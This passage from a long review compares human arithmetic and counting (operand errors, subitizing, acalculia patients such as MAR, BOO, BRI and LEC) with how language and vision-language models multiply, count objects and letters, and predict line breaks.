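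However, operand-related errors do not prove that the person tried to recall the answer. Someone who works out 7 × 8 by adding 8 repeatedly and stops one step early also answers 48. Response times help distinguish the two methods, since seven careful additions would take much longer than a second. *Language does arithmetic* notes that operand errors dominate even among highly proficient adults, who have little need for repeated addition.

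Dallaway's network made a similar pattern of errors, 90.0% operand-related and 9.7% table-related after uneven practice, and 86.5% and 13.5% after equal practice. Some of its errors were answers that became active too early. For 3 × 8, the unit for 27 rose before the unit for 24 overtook it, so the network answered 27 if its threshold happened to be low. The amount of practice hardly affected the types of error. Much more depended on the code for the operands, in which a 5 also partly activated the units for 4 and 6. Without this overlap, the network's errors looked much less like people's. In this network, then, practice mainly affected speed, while the similarity of neighbouring numbers produced the characteristic mistakes. (The network could not make a non-table error, because it had no output for 55.)

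People may also favour answers that are common in the multiplication table. In Campbell and Graham's data, 30.6% of errors were 12, 16, 18, 24 or 36, which each occur in more than one row. These errors overlap with the other categories. For example, 24 is an operand-related answer to 7 × 8 but a table-related answer to 7 × 7.

Studies define error types differently, which affects the share of errors in each type. *Heterogeneity of math difficulties and its implications for interventions in multiplication skills* has a separate category for close misses, answers within 10% of the right one. If the right answer is 56, then 54 and 55 are close misses but 48 is not.

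### Counting numbers in a model's training text

A language model's nearest equivalent to practice is the text it learned from. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted numbers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of texts on which GPT-J and some similar models trained. They counted each whole number of up to six digits, and how often two numbers occurred within five words of each other. For 23 × 18 = 414, they could thus compare:

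- **The number:** how often 23 occurs.
- **The pair:** how often 23 and 18 occur close together.
- **The number with the answer:** how often 23 and 414 occur close together.

They then subtracted the accuracy on the least frequent tenth of the items from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth. When GPT-J had two worked examples in its prompt, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Operation | Accuracy | Gap by number | Gap by pair | Gap by number with answer |
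|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |

These gaps are large, but some of them may be a size effect. Smaller numbers are more common in text, as Cacioli's counts showed, and they are also easier to multiply for other reasons. Comparing 23 and 24 avoids most of this problem because they are almost the same size. GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points better at multiplying by 24, the more common number. The comparison isn't perfect, because 24 is even and the last digits of its products are therefore more predictable. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim.

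The three counts are also hard to separate. A common number is likely to occur near many other numbers, so the count for 23 and 18 partly reflects how common 23 is. It also includes texts where 23 and 18 are, for example, the scores in a game. For sums and products, the researchers did not report how often both operands appear together with the answer, so they did not measure the frequency of whole problems. The GPT-3 team had searched its training data for exact phrases such as "23 + 18 =", found few matches, and concluded that the model had not simply memorized sums. Razeghi and colleagues reply that much simpler counts also predict accuracy.

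Number frequency seems to matter less once a model has a simple rule that works for every number. After eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly, with no gap between frequent and rare numbers. This conversion only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number. Converting minutes to seconds requires multiplying by 60, and there the gap was still between 52.7 and 79.0 points after eight examples.

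*Pythia* (2023) repeated the comparison on models of different sizes trained on the same data. Accuracy was linked to frequency only in the larger models. Differences in training data can't explain this, but the smaller models may show no link only because they get nearly everything wrong.

In the same year, McCoy and colleagues studied how the commonness of a whole task affects performance. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) and an unfamiliar formula (multiply by 7/5 and add 31). The models did much better on the familiar one, although the two are about equally hard to calculate. This is closer to an experiment than the counts are, because the researchers changed the formula and could keep the input numbers the same.

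Language models must learn more from text than the answers to particular problems. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) reports that a pretrained model learned 15-digit addition from 1,000 examples as well in base 3 as in base 10, and only slightly less well in base 19. Sums in base 3 and base 19 are so rare in ordinary text that the model is very unlikely to have memorized them.

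### Models with open training data

Since 2022, developers have released newer models together with their training texts and versions from different stages of training. The OLMo models are the main example. Researchers have used these to study frequency, though mostly for facts about the world:

- *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact occurs strongly predicts whether an OLMo model recalls it. The link appears early in training and becomes stronger.
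- Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that a model's internal code for a relation, such as that between countries and capitals, becomes more regular as the names in it occur together more often.
- *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes how OLMo-2 1B learned to compare things such as the areas of countries. In the first 1,000 steps of training, how common the names were dominated its answers on most of the tasks.

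If language models recall multiplication facts the way they recall facts about countries, the number of times 7, 8 and 56 occur together in the training text should predict accuracy on 7 × 8 better than the number of times 56 occurs alone. This is a guess, because there seems to be no published count of whole arithmetic problems in OLMo's training text.

Size matters in word problems too. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined a report that language models do worse on school problems when someone changes the names and numbers in them. They tested 20 open models and found significant drops in only eight. The altered problems also contained larger numbers on average. To allow for this, they measured the size of the numbers in each problem by

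γ = log₁₀ n₁ + log₁₀ n₂ + …

For a problem with the numbers 12 and 150, γ is about 3.26. Allowing for γ accounted for half of the remaining significant drops. Długosz and colleagues expect larger numbers to be rarer in training data, but they did not count them, so the effect could also come from tokenization or longer calculations.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists the distribution of training data as one of four root causes of models' weakness with numbers, alongside tokenization, how models track token positions, and the spacing of their internal representations of numbers. Large numbers are usually rare in training data, split into several tokens and reached through more steps, so a drop in accuracy with size doesn't by itself show which of these factors is responsible.

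Accuracy on simple sums may no longer show a size effect, because some models make almost no errors. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 100% for Llama 3 8B and 70B, 99% for OLMo 2 7B and 98.5% for Gemma 2 9B. To look for a size effect, researchers would have to compare the logits of right and wrong answers, as in the tests of the distance effect.

### How models get products wrong

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, including all 81 products of two one-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B solved 56.4%, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Llama 3.2 3B solved 25.0%.

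When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it gave a digit of the same parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. For 34 × 27 = 918, it would be more likely to answer 938 than 928. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen represents parity more reliably than the exact digit, which would fit a code that places numbers on a circle of period 2. But they did not examine the model's internal states, and the low accuracy of Llama and Gemma may have hidden a similar pattern.

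In the highest columns of long products, most errors were off by one, as one would expect from a faulty carry. However, the noisy carry that Wen and colleagues found in addition predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplications worse than a constant error rate did. This may be because carries in multiplication are much larger. In 99 × 99, the carry from the tens column to the hundreds is 17, while the carry in a sum of two numbers is never more than 1.

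*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes errors in written-out multiplication. The researchers examined the mistakes that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models made on four-digit problems in order to imitate them. They chose to imitate wrong carries in columns that add up to 9 or 10, and answers off by a random amount of up to 10 or up to 100. These categories could hide the kind of errors people make. If a model used 48 instead of 56 for 7 × 8 in the middle of a longer calculation, the mistake would look like a random offset of 8.

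None of these studies sorted a model's wrong products into operand-related, table-related and non-table errors, and no other study that did was found. Bolton and colleagues' problems include the one-digit products, but with only 81 of them, there may be too few errors to show a pattern.

### Sorting a model's errors as psychologists do

To make the comparison, a researcher could give a model all 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 and record the probability of every possible answer up to 81. This would show which wrong answers the model came closest to giving, even if it got the problem right. For 7 × 8, different accounts favour different wrong answers:

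| Wrong answer | Type of error in people | Why a model might favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 or 63 | Operand-related | Its code for 7 × 8 overlaps with those for 6 × 8 and 7 × 9 |
| 54 | Table-related | It is close to 56 and a common product |
| 55 or 57 | Non-table | It has almost the right size |
| 46 or 66 | Non-table | It has the right last digit |

The bag of heuristics makes the last row most likely, because an answer that is wrong by ten still fits many of the rules. GPT-J's addition errors and the errors that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B also suggest this outcome. A model with a memory like people's should instead put most of its wrong-answer probability on the rows for 7 and 8, well above the 47% expected from choosing among wrong products at random.

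Scoring has to allow for tokenization, because a model that writes one digit at a time produces 5 before 56, and 5 is also a possible answer. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in one-digit addition by scoring each answer as a complete string with an end marker. The researcher should also check how probable each number is without the arithmetic problem in the prompt, because a model might favour 48 over 46 only because 48 is more common in text.

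An OLMo model would be the best candidate because its training text is open. The researcher could count how often 56, 7 and 8 appear near each other and how often "7 × 8 = 56" appears in full, then test which count better predicts the model's confidence among products of similar size. Early versions of the model probably make more outright mistakes, which could be compared directly with those of the 60 adults. If practice shapes a model's memory as it may shape people's, the model should first become reliable on the products that appear most often in its training text, and 48 and 63 should for a time be its most common wrong answers to 7 × 8.

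## Seeing how many: subitizing and counting

Children count objects before they remember any sums. A person can see at once that there are three apples, but needs a few seconds to count twelve, and can only guess roughly if there is no time. Many language models that accept images name very small numbers of objects correctly but get larger ones wrong. Models that receive only text miscount letters and list items. Similar errors can have different causes, so comparing people with models requires knowing what limits each.

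### Up to four at a glance

Psychologists call the rapid recognition of small numbers subitizing. *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?* (Trick and Pylyshyn, 1994) reports that each additional item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds to people's response time when there are fewer than about four items, and 250 to 350 milliseconds when there are more. If people have to answer quickly, or see the items only briefly, they make more errors on large groups but hardly any more on small ones.

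In 1976 Janette Atkinson and colleagues used a flashgun to leave an afterimage of a row of discs on people's eyes. An afterimage moves with the eye, so people couldn't count the discs by looking from one to the next. They made no errors with one to four discs, but regularly made errors with five to twelve, even though they had at least ten seconds to look.

There are several explanations for the limit of about four:

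- **Patterns.** One item forms a point, two a line and three usually a triangle, while larger groups have no typical shape. This could also explain why people recognize the six on a die at once.
- **Short-term memory.** People can hold about four items in visual memory at once, and have to reload it for more.
- **Object tracking.** Trick and Pylyshyn propose that early vision attaches a small number of markers to separate objects, all at the same time and without attention. People then only have to count the markers in use.

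The third explanation accounts for the small amount of time each extra item adds in subitizing, because people still match number words to markers one at a time. It also predicts that people can subitize only if the items are easy to tell apart. Experiments support this prediction. Showing people in advance where to look also mattered much less for subitizing than for counting in these experiments.

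However, Petra Vetter and colleagues reported in 2008 that people made many more errors on small groups when a second task took up their attention. They concluded that people use one attention-demanding mechanism for small and large groups. This is good evidence that subitizing needs some attention, but it doesn't explain why the time per item changes at around four. The patient recordings, which showed different tuning above and below about four, also suggest two mechanisms.

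### Marking off items

In 1978 Rochel Gelman and Charles Gallistel described what a child has to understand to count. Each item gets exactly one number word, the words always come in the same order, and the last word gives the total. The child can count any kind of thing and start with any item.

The last number word said gives the total so far, so the harder part of counting is remembering which items have been counted. Even children who know the routine skip items or count them twice when a group is large or disorganized. They do better if they point at each item, if the items are in neat rows, or if they count in smaller groups. Pointing at items or moving them aside marks them as counted, so the child doesn't have to remember them.

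### Shapes that overlap

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns parts of an image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these lists to write an answer. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) suggested that such models fail at counting because, unlike people, they can't direct attention to one object after another.

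They made 3,200 images with one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapped by 60% to 80%, and had either one colour or different colours. People typed the number as fast as they could. The researchers tested models that answered at once, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and reasoning models such as o3, which write out long reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, for all images and for those with eight shapes:

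| Shapes | People, all | People, 8 | Direct answer, all | Direct answer, 8 | Reasoning, all | Reasoning, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one colour | 98.7 | 96.9 | 85.0 | 58.5 | 95.6 | 79.2 |
| Separate, different colours | 98.5 | 93.8 | 91.3 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Overlapping, one colour | 69.9 | 73.5 | 43.9 | 9.5 | 43.9 | 8.7 |
| Overlapping, different colours | 71.8 | 73.9 | 61.7 | 14.5 | 72.1 | 29.3 |

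People's accuracy fell from almost 99% to about 70% when the shapes overlapped, although Budny and colleagues write that people sustained their accuracy in all conditions. The clearer difference between people and models is that people did no worse with eight overlapping shapes than with fewer, while the models almost always got eight wrong.

People also took longer when there were more shapes or when the shapes overlapped. The researchers report a correlation of −0.97 between human times and model accuracy, apparently across the eight set sizes. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because any measure that rises steadily with the number of shapes correlates strongly with one that falls steadily. They published only relative times, so readers can't compare them with the 250 to 350 milliseconds per item.

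The effect of colour is better evidence. When shapes overlapped, different colours helped the models but made no significant difference to people. A model can keep track of coloured shapes by listing them in words, such as "a red one, a blue one", but it can't distinguish eight grey shapes this way. Reasoning models were nearly perfect on separate shapes of different colours. When o3 could crop the image, it got all the images with eight separate shapes right, but only 10% to 28% of those with eight overlapping ones.

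These results support a narrower claim than the one Budny and colleagues make. The models count well step by step if they can name or isolate each item. Their errors on overlapping shapes may come from a lack of serial attention or from an inability to separate the outlines.

### One apple to a hundred

*Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 images, each showing 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures that never overlapped. The models had to choose the right number from a list. The three weakest scored 21% on average and tended to repeat a few answers. The four strongest, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored 95% on one to four objects, 86% on 5 to 20 and 52% on 20 to 100. Above 50 objects, they consistently chose numbers that were too low.

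This resembles the human pattern of subitizing followed by estimation, but the match is loose. The test used only twelve numbers, and those above 18 were 29, 46, 74 and 100. Chance was about one in twelve, so these numbers were evidently the options. Someone who only estimated, with a blur of 0.15 on a logarithmic number line, and picked the nearest option would be right about 81% of the time on 5, 7, 11 and 18, and about 85% on the four largest numbers. The models' 86% in the middle range therefore doesn't require counting. Their drop to 52% is not what Weber's law predicts, because the large options are about as far apart in ratio as the middle ones. (People also tend to underestimate large groups, so a real person might do worse than this calculation suggests.)

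The strongest models did not rely on the total area of the objects, since they did slightly better when the researchers held it constant. Fu and colleagues then trained probes to read the number from the models' internal states. The probes succeeded early in the vision encoder in both strong and weak models, which differed mainly in the language part. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the number visually but fail to put it into words. However, they trained the probes on dots of constant size, so the total area grew with the number, and a probe could have read the area instead. Researchers who studied monkeys used control displays to rule out this possibility.

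### A finger for the model

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, let nine models point at objects as children do. A model gives a position in the image, and a program draws a numbered dot there and returns the marked image. The model can then add more dots or answer. The program doesn't recognize objects, so the model has to find them itself.

The researchers also measured each model's counting range without pointing, defined as the largest number of black dots up to which it was right at least 80% of the time. The table compares this range with accuracy on 50 images of up to 60 dots each. The pointing error is the typical distance between a mark and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.

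| Model | Range in dots | Pointing error | Correct without pointing | Correct with pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 1.6 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 10.7 | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 33.9 | 72% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 5.1 | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 8.7 | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 40.4 | 48% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 11.9 | 52% | 38% |
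| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 29.4 | 54% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 34.1 | 66% | 50% |

Some of the ranges are uncertain. Grok 4.20's range could be anywhere from 3 to 20, and Grok did better on the 50 images than several models with longer ranges.

Pointing mostly did not help. On dots it clearly improved only Flash-Lite, and on photographs of two to ten objects it clearly improved only Qwen3-VL-32B, from 66% to 79%. Models that pointed imprecisely often marked empty places. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, Flash-Lite marked the wrong spot or skipped objects far more often than it marked an object twice, missing 38 of every 100 objects and double counting only about 4. Jia and colleagues compare this with children, who lose their place more often than they double count.

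To test whether the models used their marks, the researchers secretly removed one after the first round of pointing. Gemini 3.7 Flash marked the missing object again in 84% of cases and Flash-Lite in 57%, and their answers usually equalled the number of visible marks. GPT-5 mini restored the mark in only 33% of cases. The models that point precisely seem to count their marks instead of drawing marks to fit a guess.

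But they did not fully understand counting in Gelman and Gallistel's sense. Flash-Lite gave the same number for 65% of the images when it had to mark the dots in the same order twice, but for only 44% when it had to mark them in opposite orders. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the order made almost no difference.

### A similar limit with a different cause

Several vision-language models start to fail at around four to seven objects, close to the limit of human subitizing. But two Gemini models stayed accurate up to about 150 dots, so not all such models have this limit. The human limit, by contrast, varies little between adults.

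Some of the models' direct answers also came after hidden reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash produced a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens before it answered, and 3,146 for 150 dots, so it may have counted in its reasoning. When the researchers turned the reasoning off or down, GPT-5 mini's range fell from seven dots to two and Flash-Lite's from seven to four. Hidden reasoning makes a low or high range hard to interpret as subitizing, though comparing this reasoning with human response times raises its own problems.

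Trick and Pylyshyn argue that people are limited by how many objects early vision can mark at once. If Fu and colleagues are right, the number is present in the models' vision encoder but is lost later. The two explanations could be tested with items that are hard to pick out, such as red dots joined by lines to blue ones. People should then have to count slowly even when there are only two or three items. If a model's limit comes from turning a number into words, its accuracy should depend much less on how the items look, as long as a probe can still read the number from the encoder.

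### Letters inside tokens

Text has no overlapping shapes, but language models receive it as tokens rather than individual letters. A model that receives "distribution" as one or two tokens has to learn from its training text which letters each token contains, while a person can look at the word and find each "i".

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, had Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. The basic Qwen and Gemma versions nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Larger versions and versions trained to follow instructions still scored only around 40%.

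Probes nevertheless read the right count from the state at the word's last token more than 80% of the time. They did worse at the end of the sentence, where the model has to answer. Datta and colleagues also applied the final scoring step at intermediate layers and found that the last layers moved probability from the right answer to the wrong one. They conclude that the models compute the count and then suppress it.

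The probes are good evidence that the models encode some information about the letters in their tokens. The evidence for suppression is weaker, because the researchers measured it only on problems the models got wrong. On those, the wrong answer has to overtake the right one at some point, often in the last layers, where the final answer is determined. A fairer test would include problems the models got right.

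### How much one pass can count

If a transformer counted by passing a running total from item to item, the total could move only about one item per layer, because each layer processes all positions at the same time. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it would run out of layers on a list of 40 items.

Attention offers a faster way, because the last position can look at all the items at once. The difficulty is that a head's weights always sum to one, so it computes a share and not a number. If a head spreads its weight evenly over a list, it gets the same result for 5 fruits among 20 words as for 10 among 40. One way around this is to include a fixed token, such as the first one in the text. If the head gives equal weight to that token and to each of the n matching items, the fixed token gets

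weight = 1 / (n + 1)

The model could work out n from this weight. Going from 3 items to 4 changes the weight from 0.250 to 0.200, but going from 20 to 21 changes it only from 0.048 to 0.045. If the model read the weight with constant imprecision, the error in n would grow with the square of n + 1, faster than under Weber's law. A model could therefore count short lists exactly and long ones only roughly without having anything like a human number sense.

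This calculation only shows what a single head could do, and real models use many heads and layers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes tests on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Linear probes could read the count at every depth, but in the last layer they did worse as the count rose. In the models that responded to interventions, information about the count built up across the items, and the models moved it to the final token in their middle layers. The early layers still encoded a rough magnitude even when the later layers no longer turned it into an exact answer.

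*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes errors to information that fails to reach the right place. But the title of another paper, *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), suggests there is no single explanation, and models may well fail in different ways when counting letters, repeated words and list items.

### Where a line ends

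Language models do much better at some kinds of counting in text. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that predicts such a text has to detect when the next word no longer fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published online in October 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same model that added 36 and 59 by two routes, does this.

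In one example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters with its space, so Claude starts a new line. The shorter word "tin" would have fitted. Claude predicted line breaks well for every width from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. It does so in roughly three steps:

1. Early attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
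2. Other heads compare this total with the width of the previous lines, which gives the number of characters left.
3. Late layers compare the characters left with the length of the word Claude is about to write.

Ten features represent the position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and these ranges get wider towards the end of long lines. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the widening tuning curves of number neurons in animals. The positions lie on a twisting curve within six dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring positions further apart than a straight line of the same overall size would, and an attention head can rotate it to line up a count of 42 with a width of 50.

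The experiments show that Claude uses this code. When the researchers replaced the part of the state that represented 42 characters with the part for another count, Claude's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions greatly impaired predictions of line breaks but hardly affected predictions of other words.

In this task, Claude adds up token lengths it has learned, at all positions in parallel, rather than counting characters one by one. The result is approximate. After the second layer, a probe's typical error was about five characters, though later steps probably refine the estimate. The closest human counterpart is estimating by eye how much space is left on a line. The task occurs often in training text, which may explain why Claude does it much better than small models count letters.

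### Counting in writing

A model can count more reliably by writing out the steps. If it spells "distribution" one letter at a time and puts a number after each "i", every letter becomes a separate token and the last number is the total. The written letters and numbers serve the same purpose as a child's pointing and counting aloud. According to *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), written reasoning also improves counting in long texts.

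Writing out steps doesn't help with every kind of item. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* notes that in a row of identical items, a model can't match a written number to its item. The same difficulty would explain why written steps did not help Budny and colleagues' models with overlapping shapes of one colour. In Jia and colleagues' tests, thinking step by step raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on dots from 36% to 58% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 22%.

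Gemini 3.7 Flash could count up to about 80 dots when it wrote out its steps, compared with 150 when it didn't. Jia and colleagues read its 30 written answers to images with 80 or more dots. In six, the model counted row by row and got the right total every time. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates. Only eight of those 24 answers were right, and the 24 were on average about seven dots too low.

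## Brain lesions and the ablation of language models

A stroke can destroy most of a person's ability to multiply and leave subtraction nearly intact. Neurologists call the loss of the ability to calculate after brain damage acalculia, and psychologists use such cases to find out which abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. Researchers can study a language model in a similar way by switching off some of its units.

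### What a double dissociation shows

Suppose a patient gets most products wrong and most subtractions right. Multiplication and subtraction may depend on different parts of the brain, but multiplication may also be harder, so any damage affects it first. A patient with the opposite pattern rules out difficulty as the explanation, because multiplication can't be both harder and easier than subtraction. Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

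A double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two separate systems. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons that follow one rule in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell most on the problems that fit the rule. Researchers could switch off the neurons for results between 150 and 180 in one copy of the model, and the neurons for results between 250 and 259 in another. Each copy should then do worse on the range whose neurons it lost. That would be a double dissociation between two kinds of addition, even though both sets of neurons belong to the same addition circuit.

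Evidence from patients is also hard to interpret because they differed in schooling and practice before the damage, and usually nobody had tested their arithmetic then. They may solve a problem by an unusual method that hides what they have lost. Researchers are also more likely to publish the case of a patient who has lost one specific ability than that of a patient who has lost a little of everything.

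### MAR and BOO

Dehaene and Cohen described the best-known pair of patients in 1997. One of the two, MAR, had Gerstmann's syndrome, which typically follows damage to the lower parietal lobe and combines acalculia with trouble writing, identifying one's fingers and telling left from right. According to Dehaene, MAR got 75% of simple subtractions wrong, with answers such as 6 − 3 = 7. He also failed on 78% of problems that asked for the number halfway between two others, and once placed 3 halfway between 4 and 8. He did much better at finding the midpoint between two letters, days, months or musical notes, so he had not lost the idea of a midpoint. He could still read numbers aloud and knew the answers to 2 + 2 and 3 × 3.

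The patient BOO had a stroke in the left lenticular nucleus, part of the basal ganglia. BOO lost rote facts such as 3 × 3 = 9, along with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still compare numbers and do simple additions and subtractions.

Both cases fit the triple-code model, in which multiplication relies on remembered words and subtraction on magnitudes. In *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000) explain that the model also rules out some patterns of impairment. People can add either from memory or by working with quantities, so damage should never impair addition alone, or impair both multiplication and subtraction while sparing addition. McCloskey's rival model has a separate process for each operation, so it allows any combination of impairments.

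The same paper describes ATH, a woman with aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage). She made errors on 51.5% of the numerals she read aloud, but correctly judged all 176 two-digit numbers as larger or smaller than 55. Asked how many eggs are in a dozen, she wrote 12 while saying "sixteen". She was much better at addition and subtraction than at multiplication and division, as the model predicts for someone who has lost number words but not magnitudes.

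### BRI and LEC

Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Approximate quantities and exact number words*, gave two new patients the same set of tests. BRI, a 45-year-old former secretary, had a shrinking of the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left, that damaged her language and her knowledge of what things are. LEC, a 76-year-old retired midwife, had Gerstmann's syndrome after bleeding in the left intraparietal region. The table gives their error rates on simple problems:

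| Operation | Healthy adults | BRI | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 4.3% | 77.8% | 5.6% |
| Subtraction | 2.2% | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Addition | 1.9% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Division | 2.8% | 94.4% | 33.3% |

LEC's case is the stronger evidence of the two, because healthy adults find multiplication harder than subtraction and she did worse at subtraction. BRI did worse at multiplication, which could be simply because it is harder. To check this, the researchers gave BRI subtractions with results as large as the products, such as 80 − 8, and she got only 4 of 54 wrong.

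It is less clear that BRI had lost only rote facts. In 60% of her wrong products she gave the sum instead, such as 9 for 4 × 5. She also answered 4 to 0 × 4, which people can solve by a rule without remembering anything. In division, nearly all her answers were larger than both numbers in the problem. She may have lost some of the meaning of multiplication and division as well as the tables. The earlier cases that Cohen and colleagues reviewed had shown an intermediate impairment in addition, but both BRI and LEC did best on it. (BRI's scores on addition and subtraction did not differ significantly.)

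Lemer and colleagues also compared exact with approximate addition. In the exact task, the patients had to choose between the right sum and one that was wrong by 1 or 2. In the approximate task, both answers were wrong, and the patients had to choose the closer one. On sums of larger digits, BRI made errors on 32.5% of the exact problems and 5% of the approximate ones, although she was equally slow on both.

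LEC made few errors in either task. At first she refused to do the approximate one, saying that she couldn't. She then solved it by working out the exact sum and comparing it with the two answers, which took her 1.4 seconds longer than the exact task. Her loss was therefore evident only from her response times and her own account, not from her error rate.

She was also slow to recognize small groups of dots. Each additional dot from one to three added 540 milliseconds to her response time, compared with 24 for healthy adults and 77 for BRI. Her slowness could reflect caution, since another patient, Charles, seemed unable to subitize until researchers flashed the dots so briefly that he couldn't count them. Lemer and colleagues therefore also showed LEC dots for only half a second, and still concluded that her subitizing was impaired. This combination of losses is better evidence for a damaged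 magnitude code than the subtraction errors alone, because separate memory stores for each operation would give no reason to expect it.

### Calculating without grammar

If multiplication facts are stored as strings of words, severe aphasia should damage them. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men who had lost most of their grammar after damage to the left hemisphere. The men could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man" when matching sentences to pictures.

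| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written sentences of this kind (out of 100, chance 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Expressions with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The expressions with brackets resemble sentences with nested clauses. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The men made 12 to 21 errors each on these problems, but at most four were of this kind. They also distinguished 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, although they did not respect word order in sentences.

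These results are strong evidence that adults don't need grammar to calculate, but weaker evidence that they don't need number words. All three men still understood many single words, and P.R. could say numbers by counting up to them. But S.A. and S.O. did exact sums with two- and three-digit numbers despite handling number words poorly, which would be surprising if people had to calculate in words. All three worked with numerals and could write down intermediate steps, which reduced the load on memory.

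The men's results also challenged the triple-code model's anatomy. Dehaene, Cohen and colleagues had assigned rote facts to the left angular gyrus, but S.O., the only one of the three whose angular gyrus was intact, was the worst at multiplication. He had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills, so lack of schooling can't explain it. Stored facts seemed to help all three men, who took about twice as long or more on the 13, 15 and 18 times tables as on the 7, 8 and 9 times tables. This comparison is loose, since larger products also take longer to work out. Varley and colleagues suggest that people may store some products visually, as digits.

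Brain damage can also impair one step of an operation more than others. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who was relatively good at subtraction but no longer borrowed correctly. She took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, as children often do, which gives 45 instead of 35 for 82 − 47.

### Mathematics and language in brain scans

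Brain scans of healthy people are mostly consistent with the evidence from these patients. In 2018 and 2019, Marie Amalric and Dehaene reported that thinking about mathematics activated both intraparietal sulci and areas low in the temporal lobes, with little activity in the classical language areas. They found the same in professional mathematicians, whatever the branch of mathematics.

Other studies found overlap between language and arithmetic. Tomoya Nakai and Kazuo Okanoya reported in 2018 that sentences and arithmetic expressions can prime each other, meaning the structure of one affects how people process the next. Varley and colleagues list several studies in which calculation activated Broca's area, a language region in the left frontal lobe, and others in which it did not. The 1999 experiments on bilinguals also linked exact sums to brain areas involved in associating words.

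Brain scans and studies of patients can give different results without either being wrong. Scans pick up activity that a calculation doesn't need, for example if a healthy person says "seven eights" silently while recalling 56 by some other means. A damaged brain may also reorganize over the years, so a patient who calculates without language areas may do so differently from other people. The patients in Varley and colleagues' study had lived with their damage for at least three years. *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* raises the possibility of reorganization in two similar patients and uses brain scans to investigate it.

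### Circuits for sums and circuits for sentences

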